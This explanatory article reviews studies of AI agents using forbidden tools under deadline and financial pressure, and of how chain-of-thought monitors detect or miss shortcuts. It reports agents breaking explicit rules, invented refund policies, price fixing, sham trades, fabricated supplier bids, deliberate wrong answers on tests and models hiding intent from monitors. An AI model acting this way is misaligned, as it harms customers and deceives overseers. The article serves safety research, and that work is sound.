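A tight token limit can make a model less accurate. An agent with tools can also respond to time pressure by skipping a check, leaving the job unfinished or using a method that its instructions forbid. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents use the forbidden method in 5,874 simulated tasks where the permitted method never works.

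### A safe tool that always fails

Each task gives the agent a job and two tools that could finish it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. For example, an agent that needs to read some computer logs might have a forbidden tool named `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in the agent's request. The harmful tool works, but only in a simulation.

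The agent first has up to 12 turns without any pressure. If it gives up or uses them all, it receives a message pressing it to finish, and then has up to 12 more turns. There are 12 such messages, each stronger than the last, and the senders rise from automated systems to top executives. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool, or when it has held out through all 12 messages. These are some of the results, as the share of tasks in which the agent used the harmful tool:

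| Model | Before any message | By the end, all pressures | By the end, time pressure only | By the end, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 64.2% |

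When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" over 99 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the misuse. Misuse rose considerably when the tool had a bland name such as `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, even though the instructions still forbade its use and described the same damage.

The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent overstates the effect of pressure, because the first figure covers at most 12 turns and the second up to 156. An agent that keeps facing a broken tool has more chances for misuse, whatever messages it receives. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7 to 46.1 per cent, but a model with a constant 4.7 per cent chance of misuse at each of the 13 stages would have reached 46.5 per cent.

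GPT-4o's rate of harmful tool use did change, rising to about 10 per cent of tasks after the first message, more than double its earlier rate, and falling to less than 2 per cent after the second. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose from about 4 per cent to 27 per cent after the first message. So the messages probably had an effect, but being pressured at all seems to have mattered more than the strength of the pressure.

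Sehwag and Siegel (2025), in *Crumbling Under Pressure*, say that models become progressively more dangerous as stress increases. But their score counts any misuse so far in a run, so it can only rise. On average, 35 per cent of a model's misuse came before any pressure message and another 23 per cent after the first and mildest one. The last six messages accounted for 11 per cent. This doesn't prove that strong messages have little effect, because the tasks on which an agent gave in easily had already ended by then.

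### Time against the other pressures

Each run used one of six kinds of pressure. Averaged over the 12 models, misuse was 46.4 per cent under time pressure, 49.0 under financial pressure, 48.2 both when oversight was weak and when computing resources were short, 45.3 when the agent faced shutdown or replacement, and 42.8 when it stood to gain power. Deadlines therefore led to misuse about as often as the other pressures did. The similar figures suggest that much of the misuse came from what all the runs had in common: a safe tool that did not work and somebody insisting on the result.

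The exceptions are o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models with the least misuse. For both, time pressure and scarce resources had the largest effects. Claude used the harmful tool in 15.9 per cent of tasks under time pressure and 17.3 per cent when resources were short, but in only 7.2 per cent when offered power. The differences for o3 were smaller.

Even these figures don't isolate the effect of a deadline. The "time" messages combine a due date, which moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away, with warnings about the consequences of delay, more urgent wording, extra resources and closer monitoring. The deadline is also fictional. The agent gets another 12 turns with each message, so it has as much room to reason as before, even when told it has minutes left.

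### Newer models and financial targets

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models have mostly used money as the source of pressure. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents run competing coffee businesses, and two roasters each had a revenue target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that both could record $30,000 in sales. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and refused such trades every time, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted them in most runs. Each pairing was run only three times. In one run, GPT-6 Astra suggested the trade on the first of 30 days, when it was unlikely to be short of time.

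Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) report in *Claude Coke* that financial losses can lead an agent to choose different tools, including harmful ones. They repeated their experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models. The results make it unlikely that corner-cutting disappeared with the 2025 models, but they don't show how newer models respond to a deadline.

### When an agent explains why the rule can wait

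*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes tests in which agents had goals that conflicted with a rule. In one task, the user had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the agent was not allowed to book flights. After several searches, it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent wrote that, given the urgency, it had to put the user's arrival first, and it booked a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgent wording, the agent reached the same dead end but apologized and refused.

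They measured the share of rules that agents followed at each step and the share of goals they achieved. GPT-4o also scored the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 5 for how strongly it justified breaking a rule.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure | Justification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 1.6 |
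| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline, because capable models use it to build excuses. The stronger models did justify their violations more elaborately, but they also followed more rules than the others even under high pressure. Llama-3-70B had the smallest drop despite a fairly high justification score. GPT-4o also judged all the models' reasoning, including its own. Only GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B achieved more goals under pressure, so the idea that agents trade safety for success fits two of the five models.

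Asking the agent to check its plan for violations before acting did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's drop in rule-following grew from 16.6 to 18.0 points, while Qwen3-32B's shrank from 13.0 to 12.2. These changes are small, so they are weak evidence that reflection does harm, but they also give no reason to expect a little more thinking to keep an agent within the rules.

### A fee on thinking

Most of these experiments only tell the model that it has a deadline. In a simulation by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the company Andon Labs, reasoning cost the models money. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each ran a vending machine business for a simulated year. Each started with $500 and paid $2 a day plus a fee for the tokens it used. Their instructions were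 to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited unethical behaviour.

According to their reasoning logs, the agents weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Soltes says they came to see even thinking about a refund as a burden. They also invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and some fixed prices with competitors.

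The fee may have contributed, but refusing refunds is profitable without it. Suppose 100 customers each ask for $2 back, half of them deserve it, and each review costs five cents in tokens (invented figures). Reviewing every request honestly costs $105, made up of $100 in refunds and $5 in fees. An agent that only maximizes profit would dismiss the requests even if reviews were free. Harvard's article doesn't mention a comparison without the fee, which would be needed to separate the effect of the fee from that of the refunds.

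Andon Labs has since run a similar test on a newer model, Claude Opus 5. The model reached a record average balance of $11,182 and fabricated bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

### "Context anxiety"

An agent can also rush because it misjudges how much space is left in its context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A long job gradually fills this window, and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much space remained. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model taking shortcuts or leaving tasks unfinished when it judged the window to be nearly full, even when plenty of space remained. The company called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong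 estimates were very precise.

Reminders in the prompt helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end. The model worked normally when Cognition switched on a context window of 1 million tokens but capped its use at 200,000. After 180,000 tokens, the model then appeared to have 820,000 left rather than 20,000, although Cognition would still stop it at 200,000.

This is close to a clean experiment because only the apparent room changed, while the usable room stayed the same. It suggests that the apparent limit caused the model to rush. But Cognition published no figures for the effect, and its account covers only one model in one product.

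Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied context anxiety more systematically with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. A panel of language models looked for statements in the reasoning that the task was too long for the space available. These are the shares of each model's failures that the researchers attributed to such worries:

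| Model | Failures attributed to worry |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The model that gave rise to the term was among the least affected. Across all six models, after controlling for the model and the number of disks, attempts that expressed worry were 15.3 points less accurate than those that didn't, and correct answers that expressed worry were 54 per cent longer.

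Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that worry about running out of room causes the failures, but it could also be a symptom of them. A model that is already struggling has more reason to express this worry, and a long answer gives it more opportunities to do so. The worry can also be reasonable. If each move takes ten tokens to write, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens for the moves alone, and the models' limits were typically between 60,000 and 128,000.

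The researchers trace the worry to bad estimates. Models that expressed it overestimated the tokens they needed by 24 per cent, and the others underestimated by 19 per cent. But the researchers asked for these estimates after the attempt, so the estimates can't show what the model expected when it gave up. They also divided each estimate by the tokens actually used, so a model that stopped early and then estimated the length of a full solution would seem to have overestimated.

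The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on correct solutions that expressed no worry, using only puzzles with even numbers of disks, and tested it on odd numbers. With seven disks, its rate of detected worry fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent, which is one more puzzle out of 30, so most of the failures must have had another cause. Accuracy rose more on a different puzzle, finding the shortest path through a small grid, from 3.3 to 30.0 per cent. Training on all correct solutions, including those that expressed worry, raised it to 23.3 per cent, so excluding those solutions accounted for only a small part of the gain.

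The study did not vary how large the window appeared to the models, so Cognition's informal trick is still the more direct test of whether an apparent limit makes a model rush.

### What would happen without the deadline

There are at least three ways to explain why an agent under pressure cuts corners. It may reason less and overlook a rule. It may imitate a stressed worker, since its training text contains many stories of people who panic and cheat as a deadline approaches. Or it may simply pursue the goal it was given, and break the rule because no permitted route is left. They make different predictions:

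| Explanation | Remove the deadline, safe tool still broken | Keep the deadline, repair the safe tool |
|---|---|---|
| Less deliberation | Misuse falls if the agent uses the time to reason more | Some misuse remains, because the agent still overlooks rules |
| Role-play | Misuse falls, even with no extra reasoning | Some misuse remains, because the wording is still stressful |
| Goal-seeking | Misuse changes little | Misuse almost disappears |

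Too little deliberation is a poor explanation for the PropensityBench results. The agents had plenty of turns, and the models could state the rule when asked. More than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a message, without another attempt at the safe tool. Although this looks hasty, the agent had often already learned that the safe tool did not work. Too little deliberation fits the vending machine logs better, because agents there did stop reviewing requests.

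Some evidence suggests that stressful wording has an effect of its own. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate against a clock. A reminder at every turn to "act with urgency", with no mention of the time left, led to more deals than an exact countdown did, although the countdown should have been more useful to an agent managing its time rationally. Closing a deal breaks no rules, so this shows only that urgent wording can change behaviour. Some odder cases look like role-play. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* recounts an early vending machine test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close its failing business, became "stressed" when the daily fee continued, and attempted to contact the FBI. Context anxiety doesn't need this explanation, because wrapping up is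 sensible for a model that wrongly judges its context window to be almost full.

Goal-seeking accounts for more of the misuse than pressure does. Agents used the harmful tool in 18.6 per cent of tasks before any pressure was applied, the six kinds of pressure had similar effects, and the most common justification was that the job required it. GPT-6 Astra proposed its sham trade with a month still to go. Jiang and Tang also tried shielding the agent's planner from urgent messages and failed tool calls. With the shield, GPT-4o's rule-following still fell by 14.6 points, compared with 16.6 without it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 12.5 points instead of 22.4. The Tokyo agent also refused to book a flight once the urgent wording was removed. Pressure therefore seems to strengthen an existing tendency, by an amount that depends on the model.

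PropensityBench can't test the right-hand column of the table, because its safe tool never works. Also, when an agent gives up, which is the correct response, the benchmark sends a stronger message and the agent has to refuse again. GPT-4o gave up at about half of the stages and still used the harmful tool in 46.1 per cent of tasks. An employer who accepted the first refusal would presumably see less misuse, with or without a deadline.

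## What early commitment means for monitoring written reasoning

An employer who wants to know why an agent broke a rule can read what it wrote before it acted. The Tokyo agent wrote that the user's arrival had to come first, then booked the flight. That reasoning may have caused the booking, or the agent may have been going to book the flight whatever it wrote, which would make the text only a justification. The difference matters to AI companies because they use models to read other models' reasoning and flag problems, which is called chain-of-thought monitoring. Knowing when the agent decided helps to distinguish the two cases, because text written after it settled on an answer can't have produced that answer, although it might still have overturned it.

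### Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged

*Reasoning Theater* calls reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. To look for this, the researchers took unfinished reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: making the model answer at that point, training a classifier on its hidden states, and using another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. The monitor saw only the text so far and reported which answer the reasoning had settled on, if any.

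On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started low and improved at similar rates. *Reasoning Theater* measures the mismatch as the difference between how fast the classifier's and the monitor's accuracy rise, so 0 means that they rise at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

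One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the classifier gave its eventual answer a probability above 90 per cent. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the classifier's estimate never changed. On a question about Python, the classifier initially predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote that Python 3 behaves differently, and the classifier's prediction changed at about that point.

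Some of the gap on easy questions is unavoidable, because a monitor that reads only text will lag behind the hidden states even if the model states its answer in its second sentence. The gap also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since training rewarded correct answers and did little to reward stating them early.

A "wait" in the written reasoning is some evidence of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the classifier's confidence started at 90 per cent or more and never fell below that. These responses contained about 2 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. But the model still wrote such things when its answer was never in doubt, and they did not reliably appear close to the moment when the classifier's reading shifted.

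### What later text can still reveal

A model may settle on an action before writing its reasoning and still write down what it intends to do, which can be enough for a monitor looking for misconduct. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. The reasoning shows that the model knew the right answers, regardless of when it decided to do this.

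A model's written reasoning can also affect what it does next. In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, some models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. According to The Decoder, covert rule-breaking became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added them. This makes the tests a less reliable guide to how the models behave outside them.

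Models also find it hard to control what they write while reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on tests that gave at least 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most complied less than 10 per cent of the time, although they followed similar instructions in their final answers 38 to 69 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times. Models with this little control would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of their written reasoning.

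This protection may be weakening. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has an incentive to, though doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks.

A justification can also mislead the monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots. That could explain why the monitor missed violations in both conditions, but the increase needs another explanation, such as the monitor accepting the agent's excuses. OpenAI did not publish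 the number of records or a reason for the increase. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

### Timing as a sign of a shortcut

Written reasoning is least useful to a monitor when a model takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. According to Exame, when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. A monitor that searches the text for admissions would miss most of these cases. But a model that gets the answer from a hint doesn't need to work it out, so it should commit to its answer earlier.

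Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on 50 problems from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. The model answered each problem twice, once normally and once with a line at the end saying "Hint: the answer is" followed by the correct number. The experimenters then cut each piece of reasoning every 30 tokens and forced five answers at each cut. If c(t) is the share of forced answers after t tokens that match the model's own final answer, and T is the length of the reasoning, the commitment point is

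$$\tau = \min\left\{\frac{t}{T} : c(t) \ge 0.8\right\}$$

τ is the fraction of tokens written before the first cut at which at least four of the five answers match. If that cut comes after 210 of 300 tokens, τ is 0.7. The measure needs no answer key because it only compares the model's own answers with one another.

| Runs | Number | Median commitment point |
|---|---|---|
| No hint, right answer | 40 | 0.73 |
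| No hint, wrong answer | 10 | 0.75 |
| Hint, right answer | 46 | 0.03 |
| Hint, wrong answer | 4 | 1.00 |

The run without the hint committed later in 43 of the 50 pairs. Commitment time distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.88. This rose to 0.93 on the 40 problems that the model solved both with and without the hint, so the measure wasn't simply picking out wrong answers. Visible reversals, where c(t) falls before rising again, distinguished the runs no better than chance, although Shen and colleagues had expected honest reasoning to show them.

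The result is weaker than it looks because the hint stayed in the prompt during the probe. A model could solve the problem without relying on the hint and still copy it whenever the experimenters cut its reasoning short. The early commitment point therefore shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the model took it. Shen and colleagues describe the measure as a reason to look more closely at a run, not as proof of cheating.

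### Checking early answers against the reward

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that deals with part of this problem. The researchers trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one set of maths problems, the prompt disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number. In another, the answer-checking program accepted any negative number. For the first set, the researchers counted a response as a shortcut only if the model failed when they swapped in a wrong ID. This tests whether the model used the ID, not just whether the prompt contained it.

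Their method, TRACE, also cuts the reasoning off at successive points and forces an answer at each, but it runs each answer through the checker used in training and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning completed. A response that earns the full reward at every cut scores 1. A response whose reward climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 0.5, and one that earns nothing until the end scores close to 0. A response counts as suspicious if it scores above the model's average before training.

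Forcing a model to answer early can reveal things that a monitor would miss by only reading the text. In the negative-number loophole, some models worked through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The text looked like ordinary mathematics to a monitor, but when the reasoning was cut off early, the forced answers were already negative.

In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE came close to a perfect F1 score, which combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A monitor with 72 billion parameters levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a text monitor scored below 0.1. Wang and colleagues also sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the ID numbers without being told to look for them. But the loopholes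 were artificial, and TRACE needs a checker, unlike Shen and colleagues' version.

Both methods will raise false alarms on easy questions. If a model knows an answer immediately, it will earn the reward even when its reasoning is cut at the earliest point, whether or not there is a loophole. Some easy GSM8K problems led to early commitment both with and without the hint. Qwen3-4B's choice of tool hardly ever changed, so it would look like a shortcut almost every time. Multiple-choice questions can also cause false alarms because a model can guess from the options. A model that has learned to ramble after reaching its answer will get higher TRACE scores on everything.

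If shortcuts are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 responses take a shortcut, and that a timing test catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9 shortcuts and 99 responses that took no shortcut, so only one alarm in twelve will be right. Comparing each response with responses to equally hard questions that are known to have no loopholes should help. Probing 300 tokens of reasoning at Shen and colleagues' settings also takes about 50 forced answers, which is acceptable for an audit but too much computation for every reply a company serves.

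### Does gradual confidence make a model more open?

If early commitment encourages a model to justify answers it already has, training it to commit later might make its reasoning more honest. Gai and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained with their reward for gaining confidence gradually. They added a misleading hint to each question and used a program to check whether the reasoning explicitly acknowledged the hint.

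| Questions | Ordinary training | Reward for gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15.2% | 22.2% |
| GSM-Hard (school arithmetic with larger numbers) | 5.4% | 8.2% |

Both changes are small but in the hoped-for direction, even though the reward has no term for hints. After the new training, the model still failed to acknowledge the hint in more than 75% of its AIME responses and more than 90% of its GSM-Hard responses.

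Acknowledging a hint is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because a model that ignored the hint had no influence to report. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can also shape the written steps without the model mentioning it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of whether reasoning reflects the real cause of an answer. Gai and colleagues think the reward makes the model derive its answer as it writes, so that outside influences appear in the text. The result is compatible with that explanation, but the new training may just have made the model comment more on the question.

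### When training changes only what the model shows

A more direct approach would be to penalise reasoning that describes a shortcut. OpenAI researchers showed the danger of this in 2025, as Wang and colleagues recount. They had one language model read another's reasoning for signs of cheating, which worked better than monitoring outcomes alone. But when they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the model, under strong pressure to score well, learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. A developer who counted admissions in the text could then wrongly conclude that the model was cheating less.

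Google tries to avoid this. In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes, the company says it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal so that the chain of thought stays useful for monitoring. It also calls on the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent, because it considers reading the chain of thought one of its most effective techniques for monitoring agents.

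The same objection applies to timing measures. Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalised for high TRACE scores would learn to hide its shortcut until the reasoning was complete, though they did not test this. Gai and colleagues' reward doesn't penalise any wording, so it gives the model no direct reason to stop mentioning shortcuts, but it does reward forced answers that become correct late. Once a developer has trained a model that way, late commitment is weaker evidence that the model avoided a shortcut, and the developer would need another test.

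### Continuous thoughts and parallel paths

Continuous thoughts might keep more alternatives open, but they leave no text to read, and Wang and colleagues say they make text monitoring "fundamentally inapplicable". An auditor could still make the model switch to words after each thought, as Hao and colleagues did with Coconut, and measure when its answer stopped changing. This would show when the model settled on an answer but not why, and a monitor needs the reasons when an agent does something unexpected.

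Parallel paths stay readable, but a monitor has much more to read. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of paths will wrongly flag at least one path in about 8 per cent of sets of eight, if its errors are independent. It may also be unclear which text explains the result, because a vote can discard the one path that mentioned a shortcut.

That discarded path could be useful, though, because an auditor who reads all the paths has more chances to find an admission than one who reads only the winning path. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of mentioning a hint was 25 per cent. If each of eight paths had that chance, at least one would mention the hint 90 per cent of the time. The figure would be lower if the model tends to leave out the same hints every time.

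### Translating hidden states into words

A monitor that reads hidden states directly would depend less on what the model writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which pushes the description to include the information in the hidden state.

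Anthropic used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, so it could have blackmailed the engineer. It refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the translated hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed awareness of being tested more than 5 per cent of the time. In most of the 16, this awareness hardly ever appeared in the written reasoning.

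The method's descriptions are not guaranteed to be accurate. Training rewards them for helping to rebuild the numbers, which they can do while getting details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and these agents did better than agents without it. A related technique also calls for caution, because in Jo's car wash experiment a second model's answers about Qwen3-8B's hidden states depended heavily on the wording of the question.

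The need for such tools is growing as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help within 18 months. Lindsey argues for improving, testing and deploying monitors that read hidden states directly, partly because written reasoning may reveal less in future.
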